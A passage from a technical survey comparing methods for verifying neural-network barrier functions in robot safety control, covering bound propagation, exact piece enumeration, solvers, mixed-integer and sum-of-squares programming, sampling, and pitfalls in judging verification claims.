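| 10 | 32.9% | 50.7% | 24.7% | 51.9% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 72.9% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
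| 50 | 87.5% | 92.6% | 83.7% | 89.9% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 96.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% |

Splitting matters most on the coarser grids. For the regularly trained network, it adds 29 points at 20 cells per axis and only 1 point at 100 cells, where the boxes are already small.

The finer grids also allowed far more computing time. Each boundary box has its own limit of 1,000 splits, and going from 10 to 100 cells per axis multiplies the number of these boxes by about 100. Some of the rise from 50.7% to 96.3% is therefore due to the extra computing time as well as the smaller starting boxes.

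Without splitting, at 20 cells per axis, Hu and colleagues' method verified no more boxes than NNCB-IBP. Both methods verified 43.7% of the boxes for the regularly trained network. For the adversarially trained one, Hu and colleagues' method verified 59.2% and NNCB-IBP verified 60.1%. Keeping x in the bound gained nothing by itself on boxes of this size, probably because the gradient bounds were so loose that they dominated the error.

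Splitting alone does not explain the improvement either. BBV also splits, but it reached only 49.2% on the regularly trained network, compared with 72.9% for the symbolic method. In one illustrated box, the symbolic method verified every piece after five rounds of splitting, while BBV left many undecided. The symbolic bounds seem to help once splitting has fixed the states of enough neurons to tighten the bounds on the gradient.

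### Where the rate reached 100%

In one set of runs, Hu and colleagues removed the limit on splitting and let both their method and BBV continue until they had verified every box. These runs used the car, regular training and α = 0.1, with three network sizes and three grids per size. The number of boundary boxes ranged from 269 to 1,576.

With the usual limit, the default network had reached 70.0% at this α. The later result suggests that most of the remaining boxes were undecided and contained no violations. This still depends on whether the corner test found the whole boundary.

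The running times appear only in charts, whose scales end at 15 seconds for the smallest network, 120 seconds for the default one and 350 seconds for the largest. The symbolic method was faster than BBV on the smallest network, but BBV was sometimes faster on the largest, which has hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 neurons. BBV's interval arithmetic takes less time per box, and on a network this large the time saved could outweigh the time spent on the extra splits that its looser bounds required.

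Comparing the time each program takes to reach 100% is fairer than comparing times under a fixed limit, because both programs finish the same job. Under a fixed limit, a program that leaves many boxes unverified can look fast or slow depending on how the limit works.

### Network size and ReluVal

Increasing the network's size raised the share of boxes verified under regular training but lowered it under adversarial training. At α = 0.1, Hu and colleagues verified 55.8% of the car's boxes for a small regularly trained network, with 8 neurons in each hidden layer, and 75.2% for the largest. With adversarial training, they verified 78.8% for the small network and 48.1% for the largest.

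Hu and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the condition better but are harder to bound. With adversarial training, even the small network learns it well, so the extra size only makes verification harder. This explanation is plausible, but the networks also have different boundaries and come from separate training runs.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with one based on ReluVal, which uses a different kind of symbolic bound, on a grid of 10 cells per axis. On the default network, the two methods tied at 50.7% for α = 0.5 and at 53.6% for α = 1.0. At α = 0.1, their method led by 48.6% to 47.1%. All the rates in this comparison are consistent with a boundary of 140 boxes, which would make that lead two boxes.

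On the largest network, Hu and colleagues' method beat ReluVal by 3.6 to 8.5 points. Hu and colleagues write that ReluVal is more likely than CROWN-based methods to do worse on large networks. The comparison with BBV gives mixed evidence for this. ReluVal verified about one box fewer than BBV at α = 0.1 and 0.5, but at α = 1.0 it verified 45.0% to BBV's 32.9%.

### Complete proofs on smooth networks

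Vertovec and colleagues measured how long their program takes to prove that a network is valid. The program checks both containment and the derivative condition over the whole state space. They tested tanh networks with α = 1 on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card from 2016.

For comparison, they ran the solver dReal on the same networks. The region counts below include regions that the program later split.

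| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions | Time | dReal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | No result |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result |

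The program certified 100% of the state space on all six benchmarks. On those that dReal also finished, dReal took more than 300 times as long, partly because it runs on the main processor while the program calculates bounds in batches on the graphics card. The speedup is still a large practical gain, given that the card was a ten-year-old consumer model.

Four of the six benchmarks have no control input, so the verifier does not have to choose a control, which is one of the main difficulties in the robot tests. Barrier 2 has exponential and trigonometric terms in its equations of motion, Barrier 3 has a round obstacle and an L-shaped one, and Barrier 4 models a drone whose steering follows a fixed rule. Darboux is a polynomial system that researchers often use because simple polynomial barrier functions fail on it.

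The results for the other two, 2D-Control and Cart-Pole, hold only if the program does not contain the apparent error in the printed formula for the control term.

The timings show the effect of a larger network separately from the effect of more state variables. The program processed about 63 regions per second on Darboux and about 860 on Barrier 2. The Darboux network has roughly 15 times as many weights, so the time per region grew roughly in proportion to the network's size.

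Cart-Pole took 36 minutes to verify and was slow because it had so many regions. Each region took less time than those of any other benchmark, but there were 119 times as many as in Barrier 4, which has one fewer state variable and a network of the same design. The extra dimension may not account for the entire increase in regions, because the two systems also differ in their motion and safe sets.

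Vertovec and colleagues conclude that their approach scales to larger networks than existing verifiers. The comparison with dReal supports this for systems with two or three state variables. The Darboux network has about 66,000 weights, four times as many as the largest network that Hu and colleagues tested on the car. However, none of the six benchmarks has more than four state variables. All six networks passed, so the table does not show how quickly the program rejects an invalid network.

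### LightCROWN on three small networks

Zhang and colleagues tested LightCROWN on an inverted pendulum with two state variables, a Dubins car with three and a planar quadrotor with six. All the networks have a single hidden layer of tanh neurons, with 6 neurons for the pendulum, 64 for the car and 8 for the quadrotor. The grids have 600 cells per axis for the pendulum, 50 for the car and 6 for the quadrotor.

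The LightCROWN tests used two baselines, BBV and a method labeled CROWN. The CROWN baseline is Hu and colleagues' code without the parts that work only for ReLU, and LightCROWN is built on top of this version. As in Hu and colleagues' study, the tests included both regularly and adversarially trained networks.

On the pendulum, all three programs verified about 91% of the boxes after regular training and 99% after adversarial training, and their results never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. With 600 cells per axis, the boxes are so small that tighter bounds make little difference. The close agreement despite different bounds also suggests that many of the remaining boxes contain real violations or states with no margin.

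The other two systems show larger differences. The table gives the verified rate and running time at the lowest and highest α:

| System | Training | α | LightCROWN | CROWN | BBV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | Regular | 0 | 86.0%, 116 s | 83.4%, 112 s | 84.1%, 140 s |
| Dubins car | Regular | 0.5 | 42.0%, 207 s | 42.5%, 188 s | 42.8%, 234 s |
| Dubins car | Adversarial | 0 | 90.5%, 80 s | 75.6%, 96 s | 75.7%, 84 s |
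| Dubins car | Adversarial | 0.5 | 80.4%, 99 s | 67.2%, 107 s | 67.4%, 99 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Regular | 0 | 71.2%, 264 s | 48.8%, 425 s | 48.8%, 421 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Regular | 0.5 | 12.8%, 513 s | 13.0%, 508 s | 13.0%, 602 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Adversarial | 0 | 92.8%, 903 s | 37.5%, 1,503 s | 42.1%, 1,502 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Adversarial | 0.5 | 44.7%, 1,168 s | 13.6%, 1,788 s | 15.0%, 1,570 s |

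LightCROWN's best result is on the adversarially trained quadrotor, where it verified 92.8% of the boxes at α = 0, compared with 37.5% for CROWN, and took 40% less time. Verifying more boxes reduces the running time because a program stops working on a box once it is verified, but keeps splitting an unverified box until it reaches the limit. Where the verified rates were similar, LightCROWN was not consistently faster.

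Raising α from 0 to 0.1 removed LightCROWN's entire advantage on the regularly trained quadrotor. LightCROWN verified 71.2% of the boxes at α = 0, but all three programs verified 13.2% at α = 0.1. The drop comes from states off the boundary, and the boxes contain many of these because each axis has only six cells. The printed LightCROWN formula also replaces φ in αφ with its highest value over the box, so the penalty grows with α, as it does for NNCB-IBP.

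On the regularly trained car, LightCROWN was slightly behind CROWN whenever α was above zero. At α = 0.1, for example, it reached 47.9% against CROWN's 50.5%. Tighter bounds alone cannot explain these cases. Zhang and colleagues write that LightCROWN's upper bounds cluster just below zero, while some of CROWN's lie further below, but that would make CROWN's bounds tighter in those boxes.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the width of the car's network. With 128 hidden neurons and α = 0.5, LightCROWN verified 78% of the boxes, while CROWN and BBV each verified 53%. This is good evidence that exact derivative ranges help on wider networks. The abstract mentions success rates of up to 100%, but the highest rate in the main tables is 99.3%, for the pendulum.

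### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Two of the studies tested BBV, and its results differed between them because the test conditions differed. With regular training and α = 0.1, BBV verified 61.7% of the car's boxes in Hu and colleagues' tests and 50.7% in the LightCROWN tests. For the quadrotor, the rates were 31.4% and 13.2%.

Almost everything else had changed. Hu and colleagues used ReLU networks with three hidden layers, while Zhang and colleagues used tanh networks with one. The car's grid went from 20 to 50 cells per axis and the quadrotor's from 20 to 6. Even the car may be a different system, because the inputs add directly to the horizontal and vertical velocity in the LightCROWN paper's formulas but set the speed and turning rate in Hu and colleagues' model.

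The choice of α can also reverse a ranking. For the regularly trained car, LightCROWN's rate is 86.0% at α = 0 but 47.9% at α = 0.1, while Hu and colleagues' rate is 70.0% at α = 0.1. Neither LightCROWN rate can be fairly compared with the 70.0%, because the networks and grids also differ.

Vertovec and colleagues' 100% is the proportion of the state space that the program certified, not the proportion of boundary boxes, and the program did not use a fixed grid. They also put considerable effort into training, including an automated search for good training settings. Hu and colleagues took their networks as given and note that better training could raise their rates, so a low rate may be due to the network.

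None of the three studies reports a complete proof for the six-variable quadrotor. The largest system with a 100% result is the four-variable Cart-Pole, and that result depends on the check on its control formula.

The LightCROWN tests reuse Hu and colleagues' code without the ReLU-specific part that produced the original results, so they don't independently replicate those results. A direct comparison would run each verifier on the same trained networks, with the same α and input limits, and measure how long each takes to settle the whole boundary. Vertovec and colleagues' code includes bounds for ReLU as well as tanh, so it would allow this comparison on ReLU networks.

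## Exact, solver-based and sampling-based alternatives

Bound propagation replaces the network's gradient with a range, and the width of that range is the main reason regions stay undecided. A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece, so exact methods check the pieces one by one without needing a range. Other methods give the whole condition to a general-purpose solver, or test a finite number of states and extend the results to the states between them.

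### Checking every flat piece

Let p be the gradient on one flat piece. For inputs uⱼ between −aⱼ and aⱼ, the boundary condition derived earlier becomes

pᵀf(x) ≤ Σⱼ aⱼ|pᵀgⱼ(x)|.

Only f and g vary with x. The exact method of Zhang and colleagues, who devised the diamond example, finds every piece that meets the boundary and solves this condition on each.

The cart's four-neuron network shows the benefit. For speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the boundary crosses two pieces, which meet at 5 m/s. The condition is v ≤ 5 on the low-speed piece and v ≤ 10 on the high-speed piece, and both hold. A splitting verifier never finishes on this network, because one neuron stays undecided around 5 m/s. In the faulty network, the low-speed piece extends to 5.8 m/s, so the same check shows that φ can rise at a rate of up to 0.8.

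States where pieces meet need a further condition. At least one of the adjacent pieces must have an allowed control u for which

- φ does not rise on that piece, so pᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ 0;
- no neuron that is on in that piece, and has an input of zero at x, has a falling input;
- no neuron that is off in that piece, and has an input of zero at x, has a rising input.

The conditions on the neurons keep the system from leaving the piece. At the cart's crease, full braking lowers the speed and moves the cart into the slower piece, where φ̇ is zero, so the crease passes the check.

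Zhang and colleagues prove that these conditions, together with containment, are necessary and sufficient. The safety filter has to change to match them, so at a crease it solves one quadratic program for each adjacent piece, adding constraints that keep the system in that piece, and uses the solution closest to the proposed control.

For inputs with other linear limits, the method uses Farkas' lemma, by which a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. For example, if the condition requires u ≤ −6 but the brakes only allow −u ≤ 5, adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1. The program searches each piece for a state with such a contradiction.

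### What enumeration costs

A network with N hidden neurons has up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so the method cannot try them all. Zhang and colleagues divide the state space into a grid and use bounds on φ to find the cells that might contain part of the boundary. In each of these cells, interval arithmetic shows which neurons could be either on or off. Each on/off combination of these neurons gives a candidate piece, and a linear program tests whether that piece contains a state with φ = 0.

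The tests covered four systems: the Darboux system; a drone that steers around a tree trunk; a spacecraft that must stay within a certain distance of another; and an eight-variable linear system without an input. The table gives some of the larger cases.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons by layer | Boundary pieces | Time to find pieces | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | 0.8 s |
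| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 619 s | 0.8 s |
| Drone | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 170 s | 16 s |
| Drone | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,730 s | 18 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 270 | 79 s | 10 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 12,108 s | 1,798 s |
| Linear system | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s | under 0.1 s |

Finding the pieces took most of the time in every case. The two drone networks have the same number of hidden neurons and similar numbers of pieces, but enumerating the pieces took almost 70 times as long for the one with two layers. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds as depth increases, so it leaves more neurons undecided and produces more false candidates.

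The results in six and eight dimensions need some care because both systems have linear dynamics, which makes a piece much easier to check. The paper's descriptions of the drone and the spacecraft also give no input limits. Since g is constant for both systems, if the inputs were unlimited, the interior of a piece would pass whenever pᵀg is not zero, without any search over states.

One of the drone networks shows why leaving the control input free is worth the extra work. Zhang and colleagues first checked this network, which has 32 hidden neurons, using the solver dReal and a controller chosen in advance. The check failed at a state very close to the boundary, where that controller makes φ rise at a rate of 1.30. If the drone does not turn there, φ falls slightly. The exact method, which leaves the control input free, passed the network. A safety filter could still use the original controller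 wherever it is safe.

Even when the conditions are exact, the program that checks them may not be. With nonlinear dynamics, the program has to find the worst state on each piece, and an ordinary optimiser can stop at a local maximum. Ren and colleagues point out that a passed check is then reliable only if every optimisation found the global optimum.

### Training for fewer pieces

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for verification by changing both the training and the search. Its training loss penalises boundary samples that switch on different neurons. For example, the patterns (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) differ in two places, so a pair of samples with these patterns adds about 2 to the penalty before averaging. A steep sigmoid replaces the jump from 0 to 1 to give the optimiser a gradient to follow.

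The penalty compares samples only within clusters, because opposite sides of an obstacle need different gradients. Forcing one pattern on all samples would push the boundary towards a single flat piece.

For a spacecraft network with four hidden layers of 8 neurons, the strongest penalty cut the boundary from 6,371 pieces to 627, and the network still covered about 98.6% of the user's safe set. With two layers of 16 neurons, training without the penalty never produced a verified network because verification timed out. Training with the strongest penalty produced a verified network with 13,930 boundary pieces. However, the penalty can reduce coverage. One drone network went from 40 pieces to 13 but covered about 6% less of the safe set.

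The search now starts from a line between an unsafe state and a safe one instead of a grid. It finds a piece where the line crosses the boundary, then flips one neuron at a time to look for neighbours. A linear program checks whether each neighbour exists and meets the boundary. The search spreads from piece to piece until it finds no new ones.

This search reaches only the part of the boundary connected to its starting piece. Repeating it for each separate unsafe region finds the boundaries that keep the system away from those regions. The repeated search could still miss an isolated pocket where φ is positive at states the user considers safe. The system could not reach an unsafe state through such a pocket alone, but the safety filter might have no solution at the pocket's edge.

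The program checks containment first, then the interiors of the pieces, then the creases. At each stage it tries simple sufficient conditions before solving the full problem. At a crease, for example, it first tests whether φ decreases on every adjacent piece with u = 0. If so, it doesn't need to search for a better control.

SEEV was about 5 to 190 times as fast as the 2023 method on the networks that both could finish. The smallest speedup was on a spacecraft network, which took SEEV 60 seconds, including 14 for the creases, compared with 299 for the older method. On the eight-variable system, SEEV verified a network with four layers of 16 neurons in 22 seconds, while the older method timed out after three hours. SEEV's search avoids a grid over eight dimensions, which takes a lot of computation even when the boundary has few pieces.

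The formal guarantee requires dReal for the nonlinear subproblems. The method also cannot handle smooth networks, which have no flat pieces to enumerate.

### A simpler condition for a fixed controller

Ren and colleagues avoid the creases, but their theorem covers only ẋ = f(x). Applying it to a system with a control input requires first choosing a controller μ and then verifying ẋ = f(x) + g(x)μ(x), whose right-hand side must be locally Lipschitz. As with any check of a fixed controller, a failure does not rule out φ, which may still be valid with a different controller.

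Translated to φ, the condition is

pᵀf(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary state of every valid piece.

A piece is valid if the boundary passes through its interior or runs along one of its faces. Some pieces touch the boundary only at a corner or an edge. φ may seem to rise there even though the system never enters the piece, so counting such a piece would cause a false alarm.

If six pieces meet at one state, the older method may have to examine up to 63 combinations of them, while this condition involves at most six separate pieces. With a free input, checking the pieces separately is not enough. In the diamond example, every flat piece passes with its own best control, but the corner fails.

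The program finds a first piece by repeatedly halving a line between a state inside the set and one outside. It then crosses from piece to piece through shared faces, and it finds all the valid pieces this way if the boundary is connected. For linear dynamics, it checks each piece with a linear program. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser first looks for a state where φ rises. If it finds one, the network is invalid. Otherwise dReal tries to prove that no such state exists.

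Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems with two to six state variables. They verified 17 and proved that the other 7 were invalid. In the same tests, the 2023 method verified 5 networks, all for the two-variable system, and otherwise returned no answer or ran out of memory. Ren and colleagues' program was also faster on all but one of the networks where both programs finished.

The method is still slow on nonlinear systems with more variables. For a six-variable system, a network with two layers of 12 neurons took 8.6 hours. The paper does not compare the method with SEEV.

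Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can falsify ReLU barrier certificates, but SEEV also returns counterexamples, so the difference is smaller than this claim suggests. If a candidate counterexample lies strictly inside a piece, either method can confirm or reject it by evaluating the condition there. The new condition helps with candidates on the creases between pieces, which an optimiser can return because it does not accept strict inequalities and so cannot exclude a piece's edges.

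### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") looks for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. To verify a barrier function with one, the program asks for a counterexample:

Is there a state x with φ(x) = 0 and φ̇(x) > 0?

If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the boundary condition holds. Each ReLU enters the formula as a choice between two cases, so the solver may have to consider many combinations of cases.

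When the dynamics are polynomial and the network uses ReLU, Z3 can decide such questions exactly, and any state it returns is a real violation. dReal also accepts functions such as sine, exponential and tanh. It covers the states with boxes, uses interval arithmetic to discard boxes that cannot satisfy the formula, and splits the rest. It stops when no boxes are left or it finds a box where the formula may hold to within a user-set tolerance δ.

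A proof from dReal is sound, but its other result, "δ-sat", may be a false alarm. The cart's exact barrier function has φ̇ = 0 under full braking, which is within any positive tolerance of a violation, so dReal can return δ-sat however small δ is. A function that satisfies the condition with some margin avoids this problem if δ is small enough.

The software tool FOSSIL combines such a solver with the retraining on counterexamples described earlier. Zhang and colleagues used its translators to run dReal and Z3 on their networks. On Darboux, dReal took 0.36 seconds for 20 hidden neurons, slightly less than the exact method, and 1.27 seconds for 32. With 64 neurons, it had not finished after three hours. Z3 finished on only one network, which had two layers of 10 neurons.

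The control input is another difficulty, and the usual solution is to put a fixed controller into the formula. Zhang and colleagues could not run either solver on the spacecraft, because its safe controller solves an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula. When the inputs are limited to a box, the expression Σⱼ aⱼ|cⱼ| for the best control could replace the controller, though a ReLU network would still need a separate check at the points where it is not differentiable.

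Solvers are a reasonable choice for small networks with two or three state variables, especially when the dynamics contain functions that other tools do not support. They are also useful as an independent check on another program's result.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables can only be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU neuron exactly. If the neuron's input a lies between l and h, with l < 0 < h, its output z and a variable s that is 0 or 1 must satisfy

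z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ h·s, z ≤ a − l(1 − s).

These constraints force z = a when s = 1 and z = 0 when s = 0, so the solver can search all the patterns in one problem. It uses linear relaxations to rule out whole groups of them at a time, much as a splitting verifier rules out regions.

This works directly for containment, since the program only has to find the lowest value of φ over the unsafe states. The derivative condition also multiplies the gradient by the velocity. If the velocity is linear in x, similar constraints can express each product of s and a linear function, and the result is exact. For nonlinear dynamics, the program has to bound the velocity first, so a violation it finds may come from the bounds rather than the dynamics.

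In the point-mass example, one mixed-integer program could cover all four flat pieces at once. Leaving the input free requires an extra 0-or-1 variable for the sign of each control coefficient and a separate test at the creases. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier mixed-integer work on barrier functions used a controller chosen in advance.

In the worst case, the running time doubles with every undecided neuron. The number of state variables affects running time less directly than it does for a grid. The method therefore suits ReLU networks of modest size with linear dynamics, or a containment check on its own.

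### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares programming applies when φ is itself a polynomial and not a neural network. Take φ = x² − 1, which defines the interval from −1 to 1, and the system ẋ = x − 2x³. With α = 1,

φ̇ + φ = −4x⁴ + 3x² − 1 = −(2x² − 1)² − x².

The right side is never positive, so the derivative condition holds at every x. Anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the squares.

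For larger problems, a computer finds the squares by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. It can also add a polynomial multiple of φ to the expression, which changes nothing on the boundary but may allow the expression to be written as a sum of squares. The matrix being optimised has a row for each monomial up to half the polynomial's degree. With six state variables, that is 28 rows for degree 4 and 210 for degree 8, and with ten variables, it is 1,001 for degree 8.

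If the method fails to find a proof, the claim may still be true, because a higher degree might work and some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The method does not normally return a counterexample either. Any proof it finds must be checked for rounding errors, because the solver's coefficients are approximate.

If the control input is limited, the designer can search for a polynomial controller and the proof together. This may be easier than training and verifying a network if a polynomial can describe a large enough safe set. The method does not apply directly to ReLU or tanh networks, though it could check individual linear pieces of a ReLU network when the dynamics are polynomial.

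### Samples with a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the left side of the derivative condition can change, so it can extend a test on samples to the states between them. If the left side changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and is at most −0.1 at every sample, it cannot be positive within 0.05 of any sample. If every state is within 0.05 of a sample, the condition therefore holds everywhere.

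In continuous time, this requires a smooth φ, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at creases. A discrete-time system avoids the gradient. It moves from x to a next state x⁺ = F(x, u) in one step, and the condition becomes

φ(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)φ(x), with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 1, this only requires the next state to be in the set.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the number of samples by spacing them further apart deep inside the set. They test the samples with a constant α and a margin δ, and then prove the condition everywhere with a larger constant β. The larger constant allows φ to rise faster when φ is well below zero, which leaves more room for error between samples. They divide the set into layers according to the value of φ. In a layer where φ is at most γ, every state must be within

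ε = [δ + (β − α)|γ|] / [L_φ(L_F + 1 − β)]

of a sample. L_φ and L_F are Lipschitz constants for φ and for the next state under the chosen controller.

The test used a system with two state variables, a time step of 0.1 seconds and a tanh network with two layers of 10 neurons. With α = 0.2, β = 0.4, δ = 0.01 and the estimates L_φ = 1.69 and L_F = 1.43, the largest allowed distance is 0.0029 at φ = 0 and 0.032 at φ = −0.5. In two dimensions, an area at φ = −0.5 therefore needs about 121 times fewer samples than an equal area at φ = 0.

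For the whole set, layering cut the number of samples from 2.79 million to 274,000, and the check took 15 seconds. With β = 0.8, the number fell from 2.06 million to 112,000. The program draws many more samples than these, because it discards those outside the layer it is working on.

The estimate of L_F weakens the result. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest comparing the next states of many pairs of sampled states, but the largest ratio found this way may underestimate L_F and cannot overestimate it. If the true constant were twice the estimate, the samples at β = 0.4 would have to be about 40% closer together, and the set would need almost three times as many. A proof requires a guaranteed upper bound on L_F, for example one derived from formulas for the dynamics and the controller.

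The controller is also fixed, as a small network whose output stays within the input limits, so a sample that fails may pass with a different control. A sample may also fail only because of the margin δ. The result does not cover what happens between time steps.

For a box with sides of length 4, a grid that has a sample within 0.03 of every point needs about 9,000 samples in two dimensions and 19 trillion in six. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also give a version with random samples, which provides a stated level of confidence instead of a proof, but the number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with the dimension. Sampling is most useful in two or three dimensions when a simulator can compute the next state but no tool can bound the simulator's equations.

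### Choosing a method

For a ReLU network, bound propagation can quickly verify most of the boundary, and exact enumeration can then check the flat pieces in the remaining boxes. A box with k undecided neurons contains at most 2ᵏ pieces, so this is practical once splitting has made k small. Exact enumeration does not work for smooth networks, and bound propagation is usually the practical choice for them beyond two or three state variables.

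The dimensions in the table come from published tests, where these exist. "Complete" means that the method would eventually decide every claim of the kind it covers.

| Method | Activation function | Dynamics | State variables | Control input | Complete | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with splitting | ReLU or smooth | Any with linear bounds | Up to 6; full proofs up to 3 or 4 | Free; one control per region | No | Yes, by testing states separately |
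| Exact enumeration, Zhang and colleagues | ReLU | Control-affine | 2 to 8 | Free, with linear limits | Yes, given true optima on every piece | Yes, after a check at creases |
| SEEV | ReLU | Control-affine | 2 to 8 | Free | Yes, given true optima on every piece | Yes |
| Valid pieces, Ren and colleagues | ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | Locally Lipschitz | 2 to 6 | Fixed controller | For linear or polynomial dynamics | Yes |
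| Z3 | ReLU | Polynomial | 2 | Usually a fixed controller | Yes, but often too slow | Yes |
| dReal | ReLU or smooth | Most explicit formulas | 2 | Usually a fixed controller | Only up to the tolerance δ | Candidates |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU | Linear, or nonlinear with bounds | Depends mainly on undecided neurons | Usually a fixed controller | For linear dynamics | Yes for linear dynamics; otherwise candidates |
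| Sum-of-squares programming | None; φ is a polynomial | Polynomial | Depends on the degree | Polynomial controller | No | No |
| Samples with a Lipschitz constant, Mulagaleti and Del Prete | Any in discrete time | Any with a known Lipschitz constant | 2 | Fixed controller | No | Candidates |

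## Judging a claim that a neural barrier function is verified

A reviewer may receive a trained network, a model of a robot and a report that a program has verified the network as a barrier function. The reviewer then has to find out what the proof doesn't cover. It applies only to the model, over some range of states, and sometimes to only part of the boundary.

### Why 95% verified is not 95% safe

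A verified rate of 95% leaves five of every 100 boundary boxes unproved. If these contain violations, the machine's chance of reaching one depends on where it goes rather than on the number of boxes.

The faulty cart network, for example, fails on the boundary between 5 and 5.8 m/s, which is 8% of the speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. If the boxes are evenly spaced in speed, even a perfect verifier would verify only about 92% of them. But if a planner keeps pushing the cart towards the wall and the filter holds it on the boundary as it slows from 10 m/s towards rest, the cart reaches the failing speeds on every run. Full braking limits this cart's overshoot to about 6 cm.

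The unproved boxes may also be in the most dangerous places. In Hu and colleagues' picture of the car's boundary at one heading, the two baselines had the most trouble with the boxes in front of the car, where a collision is most likely. Hu and colleagues' finest grid has on the order of 10,000 boundary boxes, so proving 96.3% of them still left several hundred unproved.

A partial proof is useful if the developer lists the unproved regions. As long as the filter enforces the condition everywhere else, the state can leave the set only through one of these regions. The developer can then split them further, search them for counterexamples, or show that the machine never reaches them. For the faulty cart, a separate limiter that keeps the speed below 5 m/s would avoid every failing state.

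### Leaving through the edge of the model

Even with a proof on φ = 0, the state can leave the modelled range while φ is negative. Hu and colleagues' point robot has speeds from −1 to 1 m/s in each direction and accelerations from −1 to 1 m/s². Suppose it is moving at 0.95 m/s, far from the obstacle, and the planner commands full acceleration. The filter allows this, and after 0.05 seconds the robot is faster than in any state the proof covers. The network still returns a value there, but that value is unverified.

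The robot can also leave through the sides of the 4 m square. At 1 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, so it will cross the edge if it is 0.3 m away and moving outwards. Hu and colleagues discarded simulated runs that left the range but drew their unsafe samples only from the obstacle. Their training therefore does not directly push φ above zero near the outer edges.

The other two robots have similar gaps. The quadrotor's tilt range is ±0.1 radians, and at the highest modelled rotation rate it can tilt from level to the edge of that range in 0.1 seconds. The car's heading range is half a turn, from 0 to π, and the car can cross it in just over three seconds. The picture mentioned above is for a heading of −14°, which is outside that range unless the picture uses a different convention.

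One remedy is to prove that φ is positive on every face of the modelled range. The state then cannot leave the range without first crossing φ = 0. A six-dimensional box has 12 faces, and the check involves only the network's output, so ordinary verification tools can do it. The drawback is a smaller set, because states near every face have to be classified as unsafe.

The other remedy is to prove that, wherever φ ≤ 0 on a face, some allowed control both keeps the state from crossing that face and satisfies the derivative condition. At the cart's top speed of 10 m/s, full braking does both. The filter must then enforce the speed limit as well as the derivative condition. This remedy does not work for the sides of the point robot's square, because acceleration cannot change the position immediately, so φ must be positive there wherever the robot is moving outwards.

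### Disturbances and model error

Wind, friction and modelling errors call for a margin in the same way as the error of a neural approximation of the dynamics. If the real machine moves as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, with each |wᵢ| ≤ εᵢ,

the proved bound on φ̇ + αφ must be below zero by at least

Σᵢ εᵢ|∂φ/∂xᵢ|.

The verifier already has bounds on each gradient entry, so it can add this term to its upper bound for each region.

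For the exact cart function, φ = v²/10 − d, the derivative with respect to speed is 2 at 10 m/s. If worn brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the required margin is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This function has no margin, so the proof fails for the worn cart. In the point-mass example, by contrast, the weakest of the three squares in the upper half has a bound of −0.83 and a gradient of (√2, 1). The proof would still hold there with an unmodelled acceleration of up to 0.83, which is large compared with full braking of 1.

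φ can stay bounded even when a disturbance exceeds the margin. If the excess is σ, then φ̇ + αφ ≤ σ. If this inequality also holds outside the set, at least as far as φ = σ/α, a state that starts in the set cannot get past that value. With σ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, φ stays at or below 0.2. The reviewer should check that the extra states this allows are still safe.

The verified rate does not show the margin. A box with a bound of −0.001 counts the same as one with a bound of −0.8, so the reviewer should ask for the smallest margin in each part of the boundary.

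The reviewer should also check that the developer has not used the same margin twice. In 2025, Mulagaleti and Del Prete proved that if their discrete-time condition holds with a margin δ throughout the set, the smaller set φ ≤ −δ/α is also invariant. With their values of α = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the smaller set is φ ≤ −0.05. By their estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, a disturbance that moves the next state by r raises φ by at most 1.69r, so a margin of 0.01 seems to allow r up to 0.0059.

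But their check at sampled states already uses that margin to cover the gaps between samples. At the largest spacing they allow, none of it is left at the boundary. Keeping half of it for disturbances would halve the allowed spacing near the boundary, which in two dimensions means four times as many samples there.

### Control at intervals

The continuous-time proof assumes that the controller can react at every instant, but a digital controller reads the state, computes a control and holds it for a period T.

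Suppose the cart uses the exact function and a filter that acts only on the boundary, with T = 0.1 seconds. When the cart is moving at 10 m/s just over 10 m from the wall, the filter lets it coast. At the next reading, the cart has about 9 m left but needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s despite full braking.

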